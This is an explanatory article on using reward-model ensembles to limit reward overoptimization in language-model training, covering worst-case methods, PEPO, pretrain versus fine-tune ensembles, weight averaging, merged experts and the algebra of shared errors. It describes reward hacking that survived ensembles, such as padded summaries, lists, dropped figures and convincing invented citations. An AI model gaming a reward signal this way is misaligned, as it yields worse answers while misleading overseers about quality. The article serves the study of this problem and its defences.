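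### A worst case from one reward model

An ensemble of five reward models also takes more computing power to train and more memory to run than a single one. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rewards pessimistically with fewer resources since at least 2024, when *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposed computing conservative statistics without building a full ensemble. Others dropped the ensemble and tried to estimate how wrong a single reward model might be.

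A reward model's final layer multiplies each number in its internal state, called a feature, by a weight and adds up the results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate how far these weights could be from the right ones, given the preference data. The uncertainty is greater for answers whose features differ from those in the training data. They then train the language model against the worst plausible set of weights.

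AdvPO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, chooses one worst-case set of reward model weights for the system's outputs as a whole. An ensemble that takes the minimum uses the worst case for each answer separately, which they consider too pessimistic. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 1. Taking the minimum for each answer gives an average of 0, but if either model is right, the true average is 0.5. To limit pessimism further, AdvPO compares the system's answers with acceptable reference answers scored under the same weights, so lowering every score equally doesn't affect the comparison.

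Ono and colleagues make the opposite objection, showing that a shared worst case pushes all updates in a common direction and can't distinguish an answer the reward model ranks securely from one whose ranking is fragile. Their method, SignCert-PO, returns to evaluating each answer separately, but still uses only one reward model.

The method works within a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. The difference is the answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that changes the sign pushes the system in the wrong direction. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the final layer's weights would have to change to flip the sign:

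radius = |advantage| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features).

The formula follows from the final layer being a weighted sum of features. Changing its weights by ε can change an advantage by at most ε times the feature distance. SignCert-PO replaces each advantage with its worst value within that range. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, with feature distances of 2 and 10. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.06. At ε = 0.1, the first answer's advantage falls to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the second's to 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Training then makes the second answer less likely, although the reward model scored it above average.

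Ono and colleagues deliberately make such reversals frequent. They set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of answers, 40% in one set of runs, has a radius below it, and the updates for all of these answers change direction. The method still improved on ordinary training in five of six settings. The win rate against human-written summaries rose from 21.0% to 60.0% with the smallest language model, but only from 89.9% to 91.2% with a stronger 3-billion-parameter model. In the remaining setting, the method made almost no difference, and a rival that changes how the reward model is trained did much better, at 78.3% against 66.0%. Training steps took about as long as in ordinary training.

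SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when β was only 0.001. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold model, which a developer without one could not do. The radius measures only how easily a small change would reverse the reward model's judgement. If that judgement is wrong but hard to reverse, the radius is large and the update goes ahead almost unchanged.

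### A worst case over trained policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also overoptimize, but it has no separate reward model to duplicate or perturb. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, therefore build an ensemble of language models instead. Their method, PEPO, trains each model on a separate part of the preference data, using small sets of added weights to save memory. It then gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it.

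Suppose one policy gives an honest answer a probability of 0.50, an exploit 0.40 and a third answer 0.10. Another gives them 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10, which add up to 0.65. Dividing by this total gives final probabilities of about 77%, 8% and 15%, so the exploit's probability falls from 40% under the first policy to about 8%.

A DPO-trained policy implies a reward for each answer, β · log(trained probability / starting probability), but again only up to a free constant for each prompt. PEPO corrects for this by subtracting the policy's average log ratio on answers in the other parts of the data. The correction uses answers to the same prompt, which may not exist for a user's new prompt.

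Nobody can add up the lowest probabilities over all possible texts, but PEPO can sample from the combined distribution without that sum. It draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability the drawing policy gives it. In the example, it would accept 65% of draws. The more the policies disagree, the more draws it needs. A faster version takes the minimum at every token (a word or piece of a word) and only approximates the exact version. Barla and colleagues found that the exact version gave the best answers and the faster one gave the best balance between quality and time.

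PEPO can provably match any policy whose answers the preference data cover well, even if the data cover other answers badly. However, the proof treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table, and the number of policies it requires grows with the logarithm of the table's size. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would require more than 7,500 policies. The experiments used two or three, so the evidence for PEPO on real language models comes from those experiments and not from the theorem.

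In those tests, on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the win rate of ordinary DPO against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The faster version of PEPO peaked at 76.1% on a Llama model, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other cautious variants of DPO. On two of the models, adding more policies to the ensemble reduced quality because each policy had less data to learn from.

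PEPO produces a sampling procedure rather than a single set of weights, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last stage of training. Caution at an earlier stage may not carry over to later ones anyway. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed preference data can increase reward hacking when the model later trains on its own outputs, if those outputs fall outside the data the reward models learned from.

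## Where the differences between ensemble members come from

Every aggregation rule relies on differences between the members' scores. If five reward models are identical, the mean, median and minimum of their scores are equal and the variance is zero, so the ensemble protects no better than a single model. How much the members differ depends on how the developer makes them.

A reward model is built in stages. The developer chooses an architecture, initializes it with random weights and pretrains it to predict text from a large corpus. Training on example answers usually comes next, followed by fine-tuning on preference pairs. Two ensemble members share every stage before the point where they split.

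The cheapest way to get a new member is to repeat only the last stage of training with another random seed, as Coste and colleagues did. Giving each member a different subset of the preference pairs adds some variety but lowers accuracy somewhat. A developer with a larger budget can repeat the pretraining run, use another architecture or collect preferences from other labellers. If the original labellers made a mistake consistently, every member trained on their labels learns it, so only new labellers can remove it.

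### Underspecification

A change of seed matters because training data rarely determine a model completely. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, even among models that differed only in their random seed.

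Suppose the more accurate summary in every pair of the preference data is also the longer one. One reward model could score accuracy, another length, and a third a mixture of the two. All three would pick the preferred summary every time, and testing them on similar pairs would not reveal the difference. The difference shows when a system starts to produce long, inaccurate summaries, which the first model scores low and the second scores high. An ensemble that happens to contain both might block these summaries.

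D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images had to use them, and a second training run would also have learned to use them. The same problem arises for a reward model when labellers prefer the longer summary even when it is less accurate. New seeds help with underspecification because they can produce models with different flaws, but they don't help with flaws that make a model fit the training data better.

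### A negative result from 2022

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement among fine-tuned reward models shows where they are wrong. Their models were small versions of DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and learned to compare summaries. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each got its own random final layer and its own random half of the comparisons.

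Collecting human labels where ensemble members disagree most has had mixed results, though those labels should be the most useful if disagreement reveals ignorance. Gleave and Irving's algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested the human label for the one with the most disagreement, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons. An earlier team used a similar method on Atari games and simulated robots, and it helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

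Disagreement could still have been informative despite this failure, because the comparisons may all have been about equally worth labelling. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels for the ensemble. This gave them the correct probability for each comparison, so they could measure the ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and reached only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training each member on its own half of the data made no statistically significant difference.

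Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members differed little because they shared a pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining, but this also keeps the members close to one another. They expected developers would have to pretrain several models or build uncertainty into pretraining in some other way, though ensembles of thousands of fine-tuned models might also be enough. They had tested only one task and one pretrained model at each size, so the explanation remained a conjecture.

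### Five pretraining runs

To test how pretraining affects the differences between ensemble members, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from Google's T5 family from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the corpus the model saw, since no run got through the whole corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task.

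The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that the article supports. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks, and from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another for the third.

On held-out data, the 25 models for a task performed almost equally well. The largest ones picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The models differed more when used for best-of-n selection. When one of these models selected the best of 64 summaries, it gave that summary an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models from the same pretraining run gave the selected summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored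 by models from the same run, but only 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. This gap was no smaller for the largest models than for the smallest.

Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two from different runs. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the outputs of the system being trained, especially if the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

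An ensemble needs differences of this kind, and Eisenstein and colleagues compared two ways of getting them. A *pretrain ensemble* had one member from each of the five pretraining runs, while a *fine-tune ensemble* had five members from the same run, fine-tuned with different seeds. In best-of-n with the largest reward models, the mean of a pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of comparisons with the unoptimized system in Reddit summarization and 81.6% in dialogue. The mean of a fine-tune ensemble won 87.3% and 80.5%, and a single reward model won 85.3% and 77.9%. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore provided less than half of the pretrain ensemble's improvement over a single model in summarization but most of it in dialogue, with a small fraction of the compute.

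Pretraining mattered more under reinforcement learning, which moves a system much further from its starting point. The table shows dialogue results for the smallest reward models, aggregated by the median. The scores come from a larger reward model that was not used to train the systems. A lower KL weight lets the system drift further.

| KL weight | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
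|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.17 |

All three systems overoptimized, but the one trained on the pretrain ensemble lost about half a point from its peak, compared with 1.3 points for the fine-tune ensemble and 1.8 for the single model. With the largest reward models, scores were still rising for both ensembles at the lowest KL weight tested, 0.01, but had begun to fall for the single model. Ensembles thus seem to delay overoptimization, and more diverse ones seem to delay it longer.

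The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. To check this, Eisenstein and colleagues prompted another language model, PaLM 2, to compare the answers. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' results higher than the single model's. In best-of-n, the pretrain ensemble had a significant advantage in Reddit summarization but not in dialogue. PaLM 2's ratings also showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had, which suggests that the scores in the table overstate how well all three systems did.

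### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs of systems trained by reinforcement learning and looked for large changes from both the starting system and the preference data. They found five that even a pretrain ensemble did not prevent:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
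- The longest stretch of text that a Reddit summary shared with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries lost their numbers.

The last two changes make sense for a system rewarded for avoiding unsupported claims, because a short summary without figures contains little that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model for this task encouraged the same simple strategy. This would explain why ensembles improved the news summaries only slightly, and why separate pretraining runs did no better than separate fine-tuning runs.

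A summary can be long or written as a list without being bad. The researchers count these changes as hacks because the changes go far beyond anything in the preference data. They picked the five cases by hand for being conspicuous, so the cases show that ensemble members share some exploits, but we can't use them to estimate what proportion of all exploits an ensemble lets through.

The labels explain some of the changes. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so all the members could learn these tendencies, which training then exaggerated. The lists are harder to explain, because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models must have learned to favor lists from something less obvious that they had in common, possibly a subtler pattern in the preference pairs or their shared pretraining text.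 The strength of this preference varied, and when the researchers trained systems on each member separately, only three of the five reached a similar share of lists. The ensemble in this test averaged its members' scores, so a more cautious rule might have slowed the spread of lists, though probably not the growth in length, which every member rewarded.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the problem to the members extrapolating in the same way. They cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where good and bad examples are hard to tell apart, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the system's outputs away from the boundary and into regions where all the members make the same mistake.

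For example, suppose that preferred summaries in the data are typically 20 characters longer than rejected ones, and that five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. On a typical pair, length contributes only about 0.2 points, and the models differ by less than 0.1. If a system writes summaries that are 1,000 characters longer, the models add between 8 and 12 points. They disagree more than before, but even the lowest bonus is larger than any real improvement in quality could add. The training data has no summaries long enough for the models to learn that extra length stops helping.

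Eisenstein and colleagues offer this explanation, which fits the doubled lengths, but they did not test it separately. Their pretraining runs also shared much, including the architecture, the corpus and the preference data. Members that differed in these ways too might have shared fewer hacks.

### Ensembles that share most of their weights

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times, and even a fine-tune ensemble is costly to run. In some cheaper designs, the members share most of their weights. In others, the developer merges the members into one model before use. The table compares these designs with the two that Eisenstein and colleagues tested.

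| Design | What differs between members | What members share | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | All weights, from the start of pretraining | Architecture, corpus, preference data | Yes |
| Fine-tune ensemble | All weights, but only from fine-tuning onwards | The above and the pretrained model | Yes |
| Low-rank adapters | Small sets of added weights | The above, with the pretrained weights frozen | Yes |
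| Several heads | The final layer | All other layers | Yes |
| Weight averaging | All weights, until the developer averages them | The pretrained model, usually the data | No |
| Merged experts | Parts of some layers, until the developer merges them | All other weights and the training run | No |

In a design with several heads, one network processes the answer, and several final layers, called heads, each turn the network's internal state into a score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* used this design, as Fu and Xue explain in *UMM-RM* (2026). It requires barely more computation than a single model, but the heads can differ only in how they weigh the features that the network computes. If none of these features distinguishes a real citation from an invented one, each head gives the same score to two answers that are otherwise identical, so the heads disagree equally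 about both answers and their disagreement can't be used to detect the invented citation.

*Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) let the members differ throughout the network. The developer freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Five members can share one large model and each store only its own corrections. Fu and Xue cite a 2024 comparison, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, in which adapters protected better against reward hacking than separate heads did.

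But adapters that differ only in their random starting values may turn out too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that such ensembles estimated their uncertainty poorly, and attributes this to a lack of diversity, much as Gleave and Irving had done for full fine-tuning. It proposes an extra training term that pushes the adapters apart by increasing the *nuclear norm* (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix that combines their weights. If two members each have a weight vector of length 1, the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41, when the vectors are identical and 2 when they are perpendicular. A second term keeps the weights from growing, since larger weights would also raise the norm.

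This makes the members' weights different, but it does not ensure that they make different errors, which is what an ensemble needs. Two adapters can change a network in unrelated ways and still both reward length. If the preference data favour longer answers, the ordinary part of the training loss pushes every adapter towards rewarding length, however far apart their weights are.

### Averaging the weights

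In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the members' weights rather than their scores. They fine-tune several reward models from one pretrained model, then take the mean of each weight across the models. The result is a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one member. To make the members differ, they vary the data order, the learning rate and the dropout rate (how often training switches off random parts of the network). They also start the members from different points in the earlier training on example answers.

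Averaging weights can easily go wrong. Suppose a small network has one unit that measures accuracy and another that measures length, and its final layer gives them weights of 1 and 0, so that the score depends only on accuracy. A second network is the same except that the two units, and their final weights, are swapped. The two networks' scores are identical for any given summary. But in the averaged network, each unit measures half accuracy and half length, and each has a final weight of 0.5. The averaged network therefore rewards length as much as accuracy, although neither original rewarded length.

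Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can usually be combined by averaging their weights, because fine-tuning changes the network too little to rearrange its units. In Ramé and colleagues' tests, averaging the weights of two such models produced a model at least as accurate as the two were on average. The same does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Weight averaging therefore rules out separate pretraining runs, the source of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

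Averaging the members' weights suppresses quirks that only some of them have. Ramé and colleagues analyze a simplified two-layer network in which each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging many members' scores scales that feature's contribution by p, but averaging their weights scales it by p², because both layers must have learned it. A quirk that one run in five learns is scaled by 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution in both.

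This helps if the features that all runs learn are the right ones and the quirks come from memorized mistakes. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. It was also more accurate on summaries from other systems, by less than a percentage point. If every run learns to reward length, however, p is 1 and the bias keeps its full weight. Ramé and colleagues warn that when each member relies mainly on length, the average probably will too.

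The main result comes from reinforcement learning on summaries of Reddit posts. A system trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a system trained on the best single one. The large PaLM model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training pairs, so any bias in the labels would have counted as quality. A separate reward model with different pretraining also gave higher scores to the systems trained on averaged models, but their scores eventually collapsed too. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but didn't raise the peak score, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

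Ramé and colleagues also found that averaging two models' weights worked better than averaging their scores. They did not test larger ensembles of separate models because of the compute required, so their results don't show whether their method beats the five-model ensembles that others had used. They also did not compare it with a pretrain ensemble.

An averaged model produces only one score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores or penalize their variance. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation, but note that a simple mean often did about as well as the more cautious rules in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests. The loss matters more if the developer wants to use disagreement as a warning that the system is producing outputs unlike the reward model's training data.

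### Merging experts inside one network

Fu and Xue create the members within a single training run. They take a network already trained on example answers and make eight copies, called *experts*, of each feed-forward layer they modify. Feed-forward layers are the part of a language model that processes each token separately. One expert handles every token, and a router also sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, they merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The expert that handles every token gets 75% of the total weight in this average, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs divides the rest among the other seven.

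The experts start out identical, and the seven that share the router diverge only because it sends them different tokens. They have the same pretraining, the same preference data and the same surrounding network. If only diversity between members mattered, this design should do worse than an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models.

In tests on a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, Fu and Xue trained systems on different rewards and had GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. With six of the seven routed experts active per token during training, the system trained on the merged reward model won 22.0% of comparisons with the system trained on the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four active, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model took 382 milliseconds to score a batch of answers, the same as a single reward model, while the ensemble of four took 1,544.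 Training took about two hours for the merged model and four for the ensemble.

Merging may help by smoothing out extreme scores, which could work even if the experts hardly differ. Fu and Xue suggest smoothing as an intended effect but did not measure it separately. The reward models in these tests were also weak. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, the single reward model chose the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged model did so 57.6% of the time. Merging might improve a good reward model much less.

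The merged model did not eliminate overoptimization either. Its gold score rose and then declined, though it stayed well above the single reward model's. The result also depended heavily on the weight of the expert that handles every token. At 10%, the proxy reward kept rising late in training while the gold score fell. At 90%, the final gold score was the lowest of the four settings tested. Fu and Xue chose 75%, which gave the highest peak, but 50% gave the highest final score.

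## Why shared errors survive every aggregation rule

All five reward models in the Reddit ensemble of Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded longer summaries, although each came from its own pretraining run. No rule for combining their scores could have removed that preference, and a little algebra shows why. Write the score that component j gives an answer as

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the answer's target quality, c is an error that all the components make on this answer, and u_j is component j's own error. The shared part, c, is the *common-mode error*. Suppose a padded answer has a quality of 0.2 and three components score it 1.3, 1.1 and 1.2. A common-mode error of 1.0 and own errors of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 would produce these scores.

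The equation assumes that the components already score on a common scale. It also leaves out any constant that the components add to every answer to a prompt, because such a constant can't change which answer scores highest. The common-mode error differs from answer to answer, so it can reverse the order of two answers if, for example, it is large for a padded answer and near zero for a plain one.

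### How many components an ensemble is worth

The error of the mean score is c plus the average of the components' own errors. Suppose each component's total error has variance σ², any two components' errors have correlation ρ, and the own errors are independent of c and of one another. Then c has variance ρσ², and each own error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging J independent own errors divides their variance by J and leaves c untouched, so

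variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)ρ).

With J independent components the variance would be σ²/J. The *effective number of components* is the number of independent components that would give the same variance as the actual, correlated ones:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians have long used the same correction when they interview clusters of people, such as neighbours, whose answers resemble one another. Afrin and Shihab apply it to reward models and judges in an August 2026 preprint.

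At ρ = 0.4, five components count as only 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent ones. A sixth makes it 2.0, and a hundred components count as 2.46. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives the corresponding limit for groups of AI agents whose estimates a central program averages. As the group grows, the error variance falls only to ρσ², so the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here. Lowering the correlation helps more than adding components, since five components with ρ = 0.2 count as 2.8, more than any number with ρ = 0.4. Correlations of this order occur in practice. The ten language-model judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) counted as 3.51.

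### Adding the same amount to every score

The mean passes c on in full, and the more cautious rules do too. Suppose every component's score for an answer rises by h. The mean rises by h. The order of the scores stays the same, so the median and the minimum also rise by h. Each score stays at the same distance from the mean, so the variance does not change, and the variance-penalized mean rises by h as well. In the formula by Hahami and colleagues that contains three of these rules, every term e^(−r/β) shrinks by the factor e^(−h/β), and taking −β times the logarithm turns that factor back into +h. For each of these rules f, therefore,

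f(r₁ + h, …, r_J + h) = f(r₁, …, r_J) + h.

Setting h = c shows that the common-mode error adds its full value to the combined reward.

In the earlier example, five models scored the honest answer A between 0.8 and 1.1, and answer B fooled only one of them. Answer C is a bad answer, with a quality of 0.2, that supports its claims with an invented but convincing citation. All five models score it 2.0, so its mean, median and minimum are all 2.0. Its variance-penalized mean is also 2.0 because the scores have no variance. A gets between 0.8 and 1.0 under the same rules. The minimum blocked B even when B fooled four of the five models, but it gives no protection against C.

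Switching to another formula is unlikely to help, because every model scores C above A. C wins a vote five to none and passes any threshold that A passes. Capping every score at 1 narrows the gap, but C still has the higher mean, at 1.0 compared with 0.94 for A. A rule would have to go against all five models to choose A, and nothing in the scores justifies doing so.

Real components rarely make exactly equal errors, but unequal shared errors survive aggregation almost as well. The five models from the earlier example add between 8 and 12 points to a summary with 1,000 extra characters. If their scores for that summary are otherwise equal, the mean and the median rise by 10 points and the variance-penalized mean at λ = 0.5 rises by 9. The minimum, the most cautious of these rules, still rises by 8, so it removes only a fifth of the average error.

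*LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which treats agreement among language models as evidence that an answer is right, reports a real counterpart to C. Asked for an enthalpy of formation, four models from different families all gave 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models had followed the same convention about units, so a check based on agreement could not flag the result. Training can move a system towards such cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a system was trained against several evaluators, and by the end their combined reward was rising while its accuracy in mathematics fell.

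### What disagreement measures

*Disagreement* among the components, measured as the variance of their scores, looks like a natural warning sign. But a common-mode error leaves the variance unchanged, so disagreement reflects only the components' own errors. Under the same assumptions as before,

average disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · (1 − ρ)σ².

Afrin and Shihab describe this geometrically. With two components, each pair of scores is a point on a plane, with one score on each axis. The mean score depends only on the point's position along the diagonal, and disagreement depends only on its distance from the diagonal. A shared error moves the point parallel to the diagonal, so it changes the mean without changing the disagreement. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that doesn't affect the mean.

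Consider two ensembles of five members, where each member's error has variance σ² = 1. In the first, the correlation between members' errors, ρ, is 0.9, so their average disagreement is only 0.08, but the error variance of the ensemble's mean is 0.92. In the second, ρ is 0.1. Its members disagree nine times as much, at 0.72, but the error variance of its mean is only 0.28. A developer who chose the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore get the one whose mean has the higher error variance.

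An exact identity for single answers leads to the same conclusion. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby:

(mean score − q)² = average of (r_j − q)² − disagreement.

Suppose B, like C, has a quality of 0.2. B's five scores were 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0, so their average squared error is 4.61 and the disagreement is 3.69, which leaves a squared error of 0.92 for the mean. C's average squared error is smaller, at 3.24, but the disagreement is zero, so the mean's squared error is also 3.24. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the identity to averaged forecasts by language models. There, disagreement is the amount by which the averaged forecast improves on the average member, but it doesn't measure how accurate that member was, because q does not appear in the disagreement term.

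Afrin and Shihab point out that discarding outputs on which the components disagree may remove hard cases, where the components make separate mistakes, and keep cases where all of them are confidently wrong. Disagreement can still help to find ambiguous prompts or badly calibrated scores. It might also identify useful training examples, although Gleave and Irving's ensembles gained nothing from choosing comparisons this way. Afrin and Shihab tested a related idea in a small pilot, using DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on either high-disagreement or random prompts. The high-disagreement version scored 0.023 higher on average with a judge not used in training, but with three training runs per method, the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot can't show whether the method helps.

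### Why the scores cannot identify the shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic of the scores, including disagreement, can expose C. Let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Adding h to each answer's target quality and subtracting it from every component's error on that answer leaves every score unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

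For example, all five models could score C at 2.0 because it is an excellent answer that they judge correctly, or because its quality is 0.2 and they all overrate it by 1.8. Anything a developer could calculate from the scores, including correlations and averages, would be the same in both cases. Adding more answers or more components of the same kind does not help, because their scores could also reflect either true quality or a shared error.

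The developer therefore needs an *external anchor*, a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check or a human label. A reader can settle C's case at once by looking up its citation. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise finds that without human or other trusted labels, or tests with varied phrasings, common reliability statistics describe the set of test questions and not the judge. One judge in the paper's data checked answers for required elements. Labels showed that it accepted 10.4% of the missing elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Almost all of its mistakes were too lenient, which no one could have learned from its verdicts alone.

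The alternative to an anchor is an assumption about how quality and shared errors differ. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the correlations among judges' scores and separates links between particular judges from hidden factors that influence many judges at once. One of these factors should be quality, and others might be length or style. By default, CARE assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation, and it weights the judges by how strongly they respond to that factor. On 12 public benchmarks, it reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods.

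The assumption is plausible for ordinary answers, which differ a great deal in quality, but more doubtful after optimization. If a trained system's answers are all mediocre but vary widely in length, the strongest shared factor may be length, and the method would then reward it. Zhao and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is to use a small set of human-rated answers as an external anchor. The second is to choose the factor that influences the judges most evenly, but an error that all judges share equally would also pass this test.

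Separating the factors also requires the reward models to differ in the relative weight they give each one. Suppose one model adds one point for every extra 100 characters and another adds two, while both respond equally to quality. Doubling the first score and subtracting the second cancels the effect of length and keeps quality. If both models add one point, no combination can cancel length without also cancelling quality. Even when the models do differ, the developer must already know which factor is length.

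### Errors in the anchor

A developer who measures c usually subtracts an anchor, which is a separate estimate of quality and often a stronger judge's score, from the components' scores. The anchor has errors too. If it contains independent noise with variance τ², the same noise enters every component's measured error and looks like a common-mode error. The estimated variance of the mean's error grows by τ², while disagreement between the components stays the same. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in a simulation of four components with ρ = 0.5, where the true variance is 0.625. As they raised τ² from 0 to 1, the estimated variance rose from 0.62 to 1.63.

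Noise of this kind also makes an ensemble look less diverse than it is. The five components with ρ = 0.4 have an effective number of 1.9, but measuring their errors against an anchor whose noise variance is half of σ² would lower the estimate to about 1.5. Afrin and Shihab estimated about 1.5 for four real reward models from three model families. They measured errors against another reward model, so the true number may be higher.

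They propose using two anchors with independent errors. For each answer, the developer measures the mean's error against each anchor and multiplies the two results, then averages these products across all answers. The anchors' noise averages out because their errors are unrelated to each other and to the components' errors. In the simulation, this estimate stayed at about 0.62 at every noise level.

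Real anchors may not satisfy the independence condition. If an anchor shares the components' bias toward length, subtracting its score removes that shared error from the measurement, and the ensemble looks safer than it is. The gold reward models in overoptimization experiments have this weakness. A pair of anchors with the same bias has it too, so Afrin and Shihab recommend pairing different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a learned judge. When they tested two reward models from different families as anchors, the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must have been a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

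### What a search can gain from the errors

Variance describes a typical answer, whereas best-of-n deliberately selects an unusual one. Suppose a system draws K answers to a prompt (the n of best-of-n) and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab bound how much that score overstates the answer's quality, leaving aside any constant the components add to every answer:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K),

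where v is a scale for the error of the mean. Their main condition is that the errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. The probability that one answer's error exceeds t is then at most e^(−t²/(2v)), and the probability that any of K answers exceeds it is at most K times as large. That product falls below 1 once t passes √(2v log K), so larger errors become unlikely even for the luckiest answer in the batch.

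For normally distributed errors, v is simply the variance of the mean's error. With σ² = 1, the bound takes these values:

| Components | v | K = 32 | K = 1,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 2.63 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| Five, ρ = 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.90 | 2.68 | 3.79 |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 2.35 | 3.32 |
| Five, independent | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.66 | 2.35 |

Going from 32 answers to a million doubles the bound. A developer would have to cut v to a quarter of its value to cancel this increase. Adding components to the five with ρ = 0.4 can't do that, because v can't fall below 0.40.

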